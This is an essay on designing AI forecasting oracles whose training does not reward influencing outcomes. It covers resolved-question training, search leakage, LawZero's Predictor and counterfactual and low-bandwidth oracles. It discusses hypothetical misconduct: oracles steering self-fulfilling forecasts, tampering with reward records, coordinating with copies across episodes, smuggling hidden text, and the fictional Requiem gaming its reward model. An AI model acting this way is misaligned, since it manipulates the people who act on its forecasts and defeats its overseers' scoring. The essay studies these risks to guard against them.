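Historical training lets a developer avoid both the wait for an outcome and the model's influence on it, because every question has resolved before the model answers. Suppose that in October 2026 a developer shows a model only information from before March and asks whether a certain bill became law by June. Parliament has already voted, so the model's answer can't change the result, and the developer can compute the reward within seconds.

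The reward is still −(*p* − *z*)², but the outcome *z* is now fixed before the model gives its answer *p*. The reaction function is therefore flat, and the proof that honest reports score best holds again. The incentivized episode also ends almost as soon as the model answers. The model can't gain by changing the event, though it could in principle still gain by tampering with the stored record of the outcome.

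### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier loss. The model saw the questions in date order, and saw each only once because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcomes. Some runs added 100,000 questions that Lightning Rod Labs, the company behind the work, had generated automatically.

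Standard GRPO made the model overconfident, with 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Turtel and colleagues blame the step that divides by the spread of the rewards, because it makes a rare, very large error count for little more than a small one. Without that step, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but the model sometimes mixed Chinese with English or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both.

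On 1,265 later questions, their best system, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier loss of 0.190. The untrained model had a loss of 0.215, and OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, had 0.202. Polymarket's prices did far better, at 0.151.

In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), the same company then trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The forecast dates ran from July 2024 to January 2025, with outcomes days to several weeks later. A separate language model read the later news and decided what had happened, without seeing the forecasts. On 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the Brier loss from 0.247 to 0.179 and halved the calibration error. A model seven times as large, without this training, scored 0.211.

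Both systems worked from news their developers had chosen. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search for itself during training. They used 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and set each forecast date 7 to 90 days before the outcome. The model could take up to ten steps, including three web searches, and then had to submit a probability. Submitting nothing earned the equivalent of a 0.45 loss, so it was always better to submit 0.5, which guarantees a loss of 0.25, than to submit nothing.

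Afifi and colleagues report that the trained model beat every frontier model they tested, with a loss of 0.254 against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. That gap is too small to mean much on 265 questions, and both models did slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 50%. The questions were hard, since they had kept only those that traders priced between 10% and 90%, but the traders scored 0.189. The model's other gains from training are more convincing. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it went from answering 79% of questions to answering nearly all of them, with fewer searches.

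These results show that a model can learn to forecast better without anyone waiting for an outcome, but they leave open how it behaves once people act on its forecasts. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues describe real-world outcomes as "independent of the model" and say they did not evaluate feedback from deployment.

The assumption was reasonable in their experiment, because the events were over before training began. It fails if the developer starts training on open questions whose forecasts people can read or, less obviously, if an earlier version of the model published forecasts on the questions that now serve as training data. Suppose an earlier oracle announced that a little-traded share would rise, and its followers pushed the price up by buying it. A new model that gives the same answer in training earns a high reward for an outcome that the earlier answer caused, even though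 its own answer had no effect.

### Leaks from the future

Training on past events can also reward a model for finding out what happened instead of forecasting it. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) notes that if a question resolved before the model's training data end, the model may remember the outcome. Developers can try to avoid this by using events after that date, but the official end dates are unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of GPT-4o whose knowledge officially ended in October 2023. When they told it that its knowledge ran to November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that month, though they acknowledge that it might have guessed.

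A model that can search has more ways to find the outcome. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. For example, a box of related articles beside a 2016 article about North Korean missiles mentioned a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions, a model's Brier loss (lower is better) was 0.24 with pages without leaks and 0.11 with pages containing the worst leaks.

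Leaks make a forecaster look better in tests than it is, but they do more damage in training, because the reward reinforces whatever searches turned up the leaked pages. Leaks are also more common for older questions. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on 46% of the pages that Google returned for questions opened in 2021, compared with 27% for 2025. A five-year question that has already resolved has to be old, so the pages about it have had years to pick up updates.

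Afifi and colleagues filtered search results with a list of blocked sites, a date check, and a language model that judged each remaining result. *AlphaBet* (2026) describes a forecaster that searches a collection of articles and can't open any published after the forecast date. But strict filtering can leave a model with little to read. In one transcript Afifi and colleagues published, the question was whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of June 2026. Filtering blocked two pages the model tried to open, and one of the model's searches returned only one article, from August 2024.

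Sometimes a model can work out the answer to a question just from knowing that the question has already resolved. Paleka and colleagues imagine a developer in 2025 using an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question has resolved can deduce that she didn't. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by now. Turtel and colleagues applied a similar rule in their 2025 experiment, but they describe it only for the test questions, so the model may have learned from the training questions to overestimate how often events resolve early.

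### LawZero's requirements

Leaks make a model worse at forecasting, but they don't give it an incentive to influence events. LawZero's design for a "Scientist AI" focuses on preventing that incentive. Its central component, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior. Bayesian updating starts with a prior, which gives some probability to every possible account of how the world works, and then shifts probability towards the accounts that best explain a fixed dataset. For the vaccine question, the posterior is the probability supported by the data available in 2026. The Predictor is trained to match that probability rather than the eventual outcome, so training doesn't have to wait until 2032.

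Most text enters the dataset as a record that someone said something. LawZero's example is a claim that global temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The dataset records who made the claim and in what context, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. An old forecast, including one of the Predictor's own, would presumably enter the same way.

Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that rewards, penalises or selects a Predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The ban covers the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions. It also covers consequences that somebody only expects or wants. For example, a developer couldn't reward a vaccine forecast because an expert thought the forecast would encourage research.

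They suggest one way to build such an objective. Let *A* be the Predictor's beliefs about the past and its causes, *B* its predictions about the future, and *D* the dataset. The loss has two parts:

*J* = *J*₁(*A*; *D*) + *J*₂(*B*; sg(*A*)).

The first part penalises beliefs that explain the data badly, and the second penalises predictions that don't follow from those beliefs. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat *A* as a constant when computing updates from the second part. For example, *A* might include a belief about how much health ministries rely on forecasts, learned from past budgets, and *B* a prediction about the vaccine. If the two are inconsistent, training could fix this by changing either one. The stop-gradient means that only the prediction changes, so the Predictor can't adopt a belief about ministries to suit its forecast.

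This construction works only if the future follows the same causal mechanisms as the past. Bengio and colleagues think it satisfies their ban, but they haven't analysed whether it satisfies the ban's stricter, mathematical version.

### Relabelling the future

The mathematical version, consequence-invariance, uses symmetry. Take a future toss of a fair coin and swap heads and tails in every possible future, leaving the past alone. The new set of futures is exactly as likely as the old one. Call any relabelling with this property σ. A Predictor *Q* is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling, the probability it gives to *y* given *x* stays the same when both are relabelled:

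*Q*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(σ*y* | σ*x*).

For the coin, this means giving heads and tails the same probability. A training objective is invariant if it gives a Predictor and its relabelled version the same loss. An objective that rewarded the Predictor for causing heads would not be invariant, because it would give a Predictor that causes heads a lower loss than its relabelled version, which causes tails.

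Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior is invariant. They require the training process to be invariant, but not each intermediate Predictor, because a half-trained Predictor will make lopsided errors by accident.

They illustrate the idea with a random walk, in which a number starts at 0 and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of an upward step equals the Predictor's published forecast, except that it can't fall below 1/4 or rise above 3/4. Any forecast in that range therefore matches the actual chance. A Predictor could steer the number to 10 by announcing 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated. Their expected Brier loss would be 0.19 per step, compared with 0.25 for a constant forecast of 1/2.

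The relevant relabelling swaps up and down, so an invariant Predictor's forecast of an upward step at any position *z* must equal one minus its forecast at −*z*. If it forecasts 3/4 at 5, for example, it must forecast 1/4 at −5. But steering to 10 requires a forecast of 3/4 at both positions, so no invariant Predictor can do it.

Bengio and colleagues describe two limits to this protection. First, it doesn't cover a target that is its own mirror image, so a rule that pulls the number back to 0 from both sides satisfies the symmetry. Second, it depends on how many relabellings turn the target into a different event that the Predictor can still be asked about, and they don't analyse how many exist in realistic cases. If the number instead moves around a ring from a random starting position, relabelling can turn any position into others that the Predictor can be asked about, so an invariant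 Predictor can't favour any position.

The mirror symmetry in the example also doesn't stop the Predictor from making the walk more predictable, which a reward for accurate live forecasts would encourage. Suppose the Predictor announces 3/4 whenever the number is above 0 and 1/4 whenever it is below. This satisfies the symmetry and favours neither direction overall, but it drives the number away from 0 in whichever direction it first went. Other relabellings might rule this out. In LawZero's design, the fixed dataset protects against it more directly, because no step of the training measures how predictable the walk became.

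The definition is also hard to apply to the vaccine question. Unlike with heads and tails, there is no obvious way to swap approval and failure while keeping the rest of the world equally likely. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that invariance is a strong requirement and difficult to test from a system's answers alone.

### Could training produce a dangerous Predictor anyway?

Removing the incentive to influence outcomes doesn't guarantee that the trained model will have no tendency to influence them. Training on resolved questions can't distinguish an honest model from one that optimizes only for low loss, because it includes no questions like the ministry's, where the two would answer differently.

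Bengio and colleagues address this with a theorem about one training run. The designers specify a harm, and a guardrail withholds any answer predicted to raise the odds of that harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if the answers that pass the guardrail would still raise the odds of the harm by more than a set limit, compared with giving no answers.

They then sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts, and let *C* be the largest factor by which training can raise that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of every band is then at most *C* × *R*. The probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is the average of these shares over the bands, so it is also at most *C* × *R*.

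If *R* were one in a billion, the risk would be at most one in a million with a *C* of 1,000, but the theorem would set no limit on the risk with a *C* of a billion. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on the arguments that both numbers are small.

For *R*, the argument is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be severely harmed, the guardrail might have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of them. If one Predictor in 100 made any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is this small only because it assumes independence, and a Predictor with a single hidden goal could make all 10,000 errors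 for the same reason.

They answer that nothing in training selects for such a goal, so *C* should be small too. It would be large only if dangerous Predictors shared some feature that training favours for other reasons. That seems plausible but unproven, and it is the step most open to doubt. A network that becomes very good at prediction may do so by learning to plan, and nobody knows how often learning to plan also produces goals. Bengio and colleagues say that neither number can be computed in practice. Experiments could refute the claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in a band, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

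The theorem also leaves out some harms that matter for forecasting. It concerns harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover harm from a single, slightly false vaccine forecast. The safety case assumes that the guardrail would be adequate even with a perfect Predictor, and that nobody has chosen the data to cause harm.

No one has shown that the design works in practice. The paper sets out requirements but reports no trained system. Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch, whereas the forecasters trained on Polymarket and news questions all started as ordinary language models, which may already have picked up goals from human text.

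### What later training runs learn

In 2032 the developer will probably want to train a new Predictor, and the new dataset will include what happened to the vaccine. The old Predictor's answer is one of the causes of that outcome, because the ministry read the answer in 2026. Bengio and colleagues allow training on such an outcome, provided that it enters a later dataset as an ordinary observation. They argue that manipulating future data does not increase the reward in the current run, because that run's dataset is already fixed.

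That is true of each run separately, but the incentive could return over a series of runs, depending on what the developer does with the outcomes.

Suppose the developer retrains every few years on many questions like the ministry's, with the earlier reaction function 0.2 + 0.4*p*. The first model forecasts 0.5, and 40% of the projects succeed. Those outcomes are already settled when the second model trains on them, so it learns to forecast 0.4, whereas rewarding its live forecasts would have favoured 0. Over several runs the forecasts approach the fixed point, in the same steps as the training method Oesterheld and colleagues discuss. No run rewards a model for making success less likely, so retraining doesn't by itself restore the incentive to influence outcomes.

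The incentive to influence outcomes does return if the developer also stores the model's old answers and reinforces the ones that scored well. This is live training because the model gave those answers before the outcomes were settled, even though every outcome is known by the time the weights change.

Selection is harder to exclude, because a company that obeys the ban on choosing among saved versions may still reuse the methods behind its most successful past forecasters. This selection can favour forecasters that influence outcomes, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, although it would work slowly if each comparison took five years.

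Repeated training can also change the world even when no model has an incentive to do so. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all self-consistent. Suppose the reaction function rises smoothly through those three points. If the first forecast is just below 0.6, the rate of bank runs will be slightly lower than forecast, the next model will learn that lower rate, and the forecasts will drift down to 0.1 as training repeats. If the first forecast is just above 0.6, they will drift up to 0.9, and the bank will probably fail. Either way, the outcome becomes more predictable than it was at 0.6, although no model was rewarded for steering it. LawZero proposes that the deployment software choose among self-consistent answers using explicit, audited rules.

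A model that already cared about later training runs, however, could use its answers to make future datasets easier to predict, and it would have years to do so. Its own training would neither reward nor penalise this, so the protection again rests on the argument that training is unlikely to produce such a model.

### Five-year questions from the past

The main drawback of training on past events is that it works much better for short-horizon questions than for long-horizon ones. Afifi and colleagues set forecast dates at most 90 days before the outcome, and *Future-as-Label* uses horizons of up to several weeks. Both used events that happened after the original model's knowledge cutoff, which limits how much it could remember about them.

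This rule is harder to follow for longer questions. Any five-year question that has resolved by October 2026 must have opened by October 2021. If a model was trained on internet text up to 2026, the answer may well be in its training data. To get a real forecast, the developer would need a model trained only on text up to 2021, which means leaving out five years of text. The developer could supply recent news when people ask about 2031, but the model's general knowledge would still be out of date.

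Putting the questions in date order doesn't solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues explain that when a model trained this way reaches a question, it has already learned about earlier events in the series. It therefore practices forecasting from more recent knowledge, over a shorter period than the question was supposed to cover.

Questions with long horizons also overlap in time. The years from 2001 to 2025 contain only five non-overlapping five-year periods, and a single event can affect a large share of the outcomes in one of them. Paleka and colleagues cite Covid and the 2024 US presidential election as examples. Ten thousand questions about 2020 to 2024 therefore provide far less evidence than ten thousand unrelated questions would, and a model that happened to guess right about the pandemic could look like an excellent forecaster.

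The future may also differ from the past. LawZero assumes that causal mechanisms stay the same, which is safe for physics but less safe for governments, markets and laboratories. Until recently hardly anyone acted on AI forecasts, so past outcomes contain almost no evidence about how people react to them. Bengio and colleagues suggest running small experiments in which a prediction affects its outcome and adding the results to the dataset. That could teach a Predictor how traders respond to a price forecast within a day, but no quick experiment can show how a forecast would affect research budgets over five years.

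The available questions are also a poor match for what the ministry wants to know. About three-quarters of the training questions that Afifi and colleagues used concern politics, cryptocurrency or finance. A developer could collect thousands of resolved questions about elections and prices and still have almost none about whether a medical research programme would succeed.

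## Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

An oracle learns little about research budgets five years ahead from resolved questions, so a developer might prefer to train it on the ministry's own open questions. But the ministry reads the answers and reacts to them. The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed in 2017, avoids this problem by earning reward only for answers that nobody reads.

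### How erasure works

The health ministry asks whether there will be a vaccine by the end of 2031, and the oracle gives a probability. A random draw then decides whether the answer will be scored. With a small probability, say 1%, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automated program then stores the hidden answer, waits until the question resolves and computes the reward with a proper scoring rule. The other 99% of the time, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down before the ministry sees the answer.

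The reward is *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*), where *S* is the score of the report *o* against the outcome *F*, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. With the negative Brier loss as the score and an erasure probability of ε, the expected reward for reporting *p* is

−ε[(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)],

where *q* is the chance of a vaccine if nobody reads the forecast. Since *q* doesn't depend on *p*, the oracle can't shrink the last term, and it does best by reporting *q*. The value of ε affects how often the oracle earns a reward but not which report is best.

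An AI can increase its reward by influencing an outcome only if somebody reacts to its answer and the reward depends on what happens next. After an erasure, the reward depends on the outcome, but nobody can react to the answer. Without an erasure, the ministry may react, but the reward is zero whatever happens. Everitt and colleagues show that in a causal influence diagram of this design, the actual world no longer has an arrow to the reward.

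Suppose the reaction function is again 0.2 + 0.4*p*, and the vaccine has a 30% chance if nobody reads a forecast. The counterfactual oracle reports 0.3, and the chance becomes 32% once the ministry reads this forecast. An oracle rewarded for read answers would report 0.

The draw has to come after the answer, and the oracle must be unable to predict it. Otherwise the oracle could answer accurately only when it expected to be scored. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes the same point about a closely related method in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Any case may be chosen for training, but only after the system has acted, so the system can't behave differently in the training cases. The oracle must also be unable to influence the draw. The negative Brier loss is never above zero, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by making sure people read its answers,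 which go unscored.

### When the episode ends

If the oracle were still collecting reward when the ministry read its answer, it would have a reason to give whichever answer would get it released. The design therefore ends the episode before the ministry reads the answer. When an answer is going to be read, the episode lasts only a few seconds, so nothing the ministry does afterwards can affect the reward.

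An erased answer's episode runs until the question resolves, which for the vaccine question is January 2032. Such a long incentivized episode is what makes late rewards risky, but here it occurs only when the answer is hidden from readers.

Hiding a forecast only stops the oracle from influencing the outcome through people who read it. An oracle that also analysed a vaccine laboratory's trial data could still do the analysis badly to help its forecast come true, so the developer would have to keep it away from such work until the question resolved.

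The program that computes the reward also has to be secure. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post that restates the design in machine-learning terms, at first argued that there is nothing to hack if the program simply compares a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome. A commenter objected that the comparison still runs on a physical machine, which the oracle might find a way to affect, and the post's author later had second thoughts. The risk seems smaller than with a human judge, but the stored answer and the recorded outcome would have to be protected over five years.

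### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a toy problem in which an oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If investors and customers see it, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the prediction. The oracle is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. Its only input is which company the question is about, and it learns only from erased answers.

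Call a company's unread profit *c*. The network learns to predict *c*, and its error on erased questions falls to zero. When people read the prediction *c*, the company earns

0.7*c* + 0.6*c* = 1.3*c*.

A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8. The error on read questions never disappears, because the oracle predicts what a company would earn if nobody read the answer. Even if the oracle has learned every *c* exactly, its squared error on these questions is 0.09*c*², which averages about 19 over the 26 companies.

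A self-confirming prediction *x* satisfies *x* = 0.7*c* + 0.6*x*, which gives *x* = 1.75*c*, or 10.5 for the company with an unread profit of 6. An oracle trained on read answers would have no error if it learned to predict this value, so it would beat the counterfactual oracle by the usual measure of accuracy.

The experiment confirms that erasure makes the network learn the unread value, but it provides little evidence about manipulation. Profits in this toy world follow exactly from the company and the prediction, so an oracle has no uncertainty to reduce by misreporting, and the network has no information about investors that it could exploit.

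### The price on slow questions

Suppose the developer asks 1,000 five-year questions and erases 1% of the answers. Five years later, the developer can reward about ten answers. The average Brier loss on ten questions has a standard error of about 0.06, more than three times the superforecasters' lead over the best AI models in late 2025. FutureWorld's eight-day training run used roughly 4,000 questions. At a 1% erasure rate, collecting that many erased answers would take 400,000 questions.

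Erasing more answers helps the oracle learn but makes it less useful. If half are erased, the developer gets 500 rewards and the ministry gets an answer only half the time. Exempting the most important questions from erasure wouldn't work, because an oracle that could recognise them would have no incentive to answer them well. In the comments on *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 call for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, one reader suggests "erasure insurance" to compensate clients whose answers are erased. A more practical compromise is to train the oracle on resolved questions first and use erasures only to correct for what has changed since. For five-year questions, though, those corrections would be based on forecasts made five years earlier.

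The ten erased answers have to stay secret until they are scored. If an employee looks up the vaccine forecast in 2028 and mentions it to an investor, it no longer counts as unread. A developer who used FutureWorld's method, which compares four answers to each question, would have to hide all four. Otherwise the ministry could read one and change the outcome used to score the others.

The ministry also can't put an erased question to a second oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people had read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect users to do it anyway, perhaps after rephrasing the question. They also point out that answers to related questions can reveal the hidden answer. If the ministry loses its vaccine forecast and asks instead about the budget of the leading vaccine laboratory, it may learn much the same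 thing.

The developer can reduce such leaks by putting related questions in a single batch and erasing either all of the answers or none. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward allows this because it can add up the scores for many answers. But if the developer put all 1,000 questions in one batch, there would be a 99% chance that none of the answers earned a reward.

Questions about decisions cost even more. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. So if the ministry wants to know whether a vaccine programme would succeed, it has to promise in advance to fund the programme whenever the answer is erased, and an erasure would then mean spending five years of research money to score one forecast.

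### When other oracles are answering too

A counterfactual oracle predicts as though nobody will read its answer, but people may still read other forecasters' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have such an oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though its own answer were hidden, but takes into account that people will see the other's.

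Suppose people react to whichever forecast they see, following the vaccine's reaction function. If the first oracle predicts 0.3, the second should predict 0.32. The first should then predict 0.328, and so on. The two forecasts agree only at the fixed point, 0.33, where a single oracle trained towards a fixed point would also end up.

This seems fairly harmless in the vaccine example, since neither oracle gains by making the vaccine less likely, and 0.33 is more accurate than 0.3. Having several fixed points, as in the bank-run example, is more worrying because the two oracles could settle on the forecast that makes the bank fail without anyone having chosen it.

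A commenter on the machine-learning post attributes the problem to separate random draws. If two companies each erase 1% of their answers independently, people see neither forecast on only one question in 10,000. Sharing a draw would raise this to one in 100, but the companies would have to agree on which questions were the same and keep the same answers secret for five years. They would also have to withhold answers to those questions from any new models they released in the meantime.

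Rubi and Johannes also consider oracles that predict a world in which oracles can't exist. That would remove the interaction, but nobody knows how to train for it, because a developer can't randomly remove oracles from the world the way they can randomly hide an answer. They suggest a less drastic version in which the oracle predicts what would happen if people received the answer of a much simpler oracle with fixed probabilities.

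### Oracles that plan across questions

One worry is that an oracle could give a manipulative answer every time until people eventually read one. Armstrong and O'Rourke respond that the reward is episodic, so an oracle that maximises it has no incentive to influence anything after the current question.

An oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions would have such an interest, and erasure would hardly discourage it. Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being erased, and the oracle shades a forecast by 0.1. If people read the forecast, one later question becomes easier to predict, which raises the oracle's expected score on it by 0.02. The oracle loses 0.01 from the shading if the forecast is erased, or 0.0001 on average. It gains 0.02 if people read the forecast and the later answer is erased, or about 0.0002 on average. Without erasure, it would lose 0.01 and gain 0.02.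 Erasure shrinks the loss and the gain by about the same factor, so shading the forecast still raises the oracle's total expected reward.

People disagree about whether training would produce an oracle like this. The machine-learning post lists it among the problems the design doesn't solve. One commenter describes an algorithm that scrambles a model's weights after every failure and leaves them alone after every success. After a long enough run, the surviving model is one that keeps succeeding, so the algorithm favours models that arrange their later successes, even though it only checks the current episode. The commenter later concluded that the argument doesn't apply to common methods such as gradient descent, which adjust the weights to lower the current episode's loss and so discourage sacrificing that episode for later ones. They still thought it applied to evolutionary algorithms.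 Another commenter replied that gradient descent might produce a model that plans across episodes anyway, if such models are simpler or easier to find.

The ordinary updates seem safe on this point because they credit an answer only with its own score, which is also what protected most of Krueger and colleagues' learners. Selection is harder to control. A developer comparing two oracles should look only at erased answers, but after five years it would have ten of those and 990 read ones. Customers would see only the read answers, and an oracle that made its forecasts come true would look better on those.

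Rubi and Johannes also warn that even an oracle that cares only about the current question might treat its own choice as evidence about what its copies will choose. It could then accept a slightly worse forecast to help its copies, expecting them to do the same for it. They think this is especially likely when the oracle expects more questions before the current one resolves, as it almost certainly would on a five-year question.

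### A forecast about a world without readers

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the oracle's answer assumes nobody will read it, which is false once the person who asked reads the reply. If the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, the answer describes what would have happened if nobody had read it, rather than what will happen. Heitzig would instead ask what will happen once people have read the answer. That question can have several self-consistent answers, so the oracle would report a set of probabilities.

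How much this matters depends on the purpose of the question. In Boeken and colleagues' Covid example, a counterfactual oracle forecasts an outbreak with certainty. Policymakers read the forecast and order distancing, which prevents the outbreak. The forecast is as wrong as it could be, but it was exactly what they needed to know. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies.

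A hospital deciding how many beds to prepare needs a forecast that accounts for what policymakers do after reading it, because their actions affect the number of patients. The ministry can use 0.3 as a baseline for deciding whether to fund research, but a drug company planning its factories wants to know the chance after the ministry has decided.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a way to estimate how much reading an answer could change the outcome. The developer asks for one prediction that assumes the answer will be erased before anyone reads it and another that doesn't, then measures the gap between them. The second prediction has all the problems of a self-fulfilling forecast, so it would be safer to use the gap to screen questions and keep that prediction private.

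Predicting the world without readers may also bring harmful text into this one. Suppose the ministry asks the oracle to predict the text of a report it will publish in 2031. If the oracle predicts that a hostile AI will control the ministry's publications by then, its best prediction of the report is whatever that AI would write, and people would read it in 2026. Comments on *Contest* raised this worry and added that such text could pass backwards through a chain of oracles, each predicting the next one's output. One proposed precaution is to stop using oracles for *N* days whenever an *N*-day question is erased. With 1,000 five-year questions and a 1% erasure rate, at least one erasure is practically certain, so the ministry would have to stop using oracles for five years. It makes more sense to restrict the oracle's output, since a single probability has little room for a hidden message.

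### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design does this. The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that people have checked in advance, such as "yes" and "no", or the names of companies on a stock exchange. People read every answer, and the reward depends on what then happens. If the question is which of *n* companies will have the best-performing shares next week, and the chosen company comes in at rank *r*, the reward could be

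(*n* − *r*)/(*n* − 1),

which is 1 for the best performer and 0 for the worst.

The list prevents the oracle from writing a persuasive explanation, but the oracle can still influence the outcome with the answers on the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

The vaccine question passes this test. Suppose the ministry treats "no" as a forecast of 0 and "yes" as a forecast of 1. If the oracle stays silent, the chance of a vaccine is 30%, so "no" is the better answer. If the oracle speaks, an announced "no" is right 80% of the time and an announced "yes" 60%, so "no" is still better. But saying "no" lowers the chance of a vaccine from 30% to 20%. The condition guarantees that the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle would, but it does not stop that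 answer from changing the outcome. The little-traded share is worse, because "rise" and "fall" would each come true 95% of the time if announced, so the oracle would in effect decide which happened.

The design can handle questions that have no obvious right answer even afterwards. To find the best of many research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke would fund the one the oracle names and another picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice did. That judgement can be entirely subjective. Funding two programmes would give the ministry a comparison it lacks if it funds only the recommended one, but it would have to pay for a programme that nobody recommended.

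The low-bandwidth oracle becomes very slow when answers take years to check. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer, but the combined message might be dangerous. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider splitting the answer safe only if the developer can check and reward the first half before asking for the second. If each half takes five years to check, the full answer takes ten.

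### Erasing the answer only in a model

Holtman proposes a counterfactual oracle that never withholds its answers. One part of the system learns a model of the world from past observations, and another uses that model to choose an answer. Before the choice, the designers change the model so that people in it always see a blank screen. The oracle picks the answer that best predicts the outcome in this altered model, then displays it in the real world.

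For the vaccine question, the oracle would estimate how likely a vaccine is if the ministry sees a blank screen in 2026, and the ministry would read that estimate immediately. Nobody has to keep ten answers secret or go without a forecast, and the oracle can choose well without first waiting until 2032 for a reward.

The difficulty is now in the learning part, which has to predict how people behave when they see a blank screen. People never see one in Holtman's design, so the record contains no examples. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures, which Holtman describes as a form of exploration, do provide them. Holtman suggests instead using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer contains as little information about vaccines as a blank screen would. The problem of several oracles also remains, because people in the altered model might respond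 to the blank screen by asking another oracle.

The blank-screen world never happens, so nobody would find out if the model of it were wrong. Rubi and Johannes warn that training might then favour a less accurate version of that world that is easier to predict. Holtman's design also assumes a system with a separate world model that people can edit, which today's language models don't have. He reports no experiment with the oracle. For now, historical records are a good substitute for the missing examples, since health ministries set their budgets for decades without AI forecasts. Those records will become less relevant as more ministries start reading such forecasts.

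## Replacing one distant reward with a chain of near ones

Erasure stops readers from influencing the outcome, but the developer still can't score a hidden answer to the vaccine question until January 2032. Armstrong's *Contest* required entrants to choose the length of each episode, and the oracle had to receive its loss before the episode ended. If nobody knew the outcome by then, the entrant had to explain how to estimate it. In Armstrong's example of choosing research to fund, people judge the results after a year as a proxy for the research's lasting value, which might take much longer to become clear.

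With one-month episodes, the developer would have to score the vaccine forecast in November 2026, using some estimate of how likely a vaccine seemed at that point. A crowd of forecasters could supply that estimate, or the developer could check whether the oracle's answers to related questions are consistent with one another.

### Long-range answers that only look good

Scoring a forecast before its question resolves can teach a model to please the grader. *Recursive forecasting*, a proposal by Arun that Redwood Research published in April 2026, illustrates this with an imaginary model called Requiem. In the scenario, set in August 2032, Requiem's forecasts are excellent one or two weeks ahead and better than the best humans' at one month. Its forecast of an election three months away comes with unusually polished and persuasive reasoning. Over the next few weeks, events contradict that reasoning,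 even on points that Requiem's short-range record suggests it should have got right.

Requiem's developers had always rewarded it soon after it answered. They could compare a forecast with the outcome only if the question resolved within about a month. For longer questions, they used a reward model, a program that grades answers immediately. Requiem therefore learned to forecast the coming month accurately, but for anything later it learned to give answers that the reward model graded highly. It was largely capable of forecasting well three months ahead, but its training had never rewarded it for doing so.

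The story is fiction, and the proposal includes no experiment. But the mechanism is plausible, because a grader that can't check a forecast must judge it mostly by how convincing it looks.

### Scoring each forecast against the next

Arun's solution is to ask for a forecast every month and score each one against the next. The probabilities in this version of the election example are invented.

| Date | Question for the model | Answer | Loss, once the next answer or the result is in |
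|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | What will you forecast on 7 September about your October forecast? | 0.55 | (0.55 − 0.60)² = 0.0025 |
| 7 September | What will you forecast on 7 October about the election? | 0.60 | (0.60 − 0.70)² = 0.0100 |
| 7 October | Will this candidate win? | 0.70 | (0.70 − 1)² = 0.0900 |

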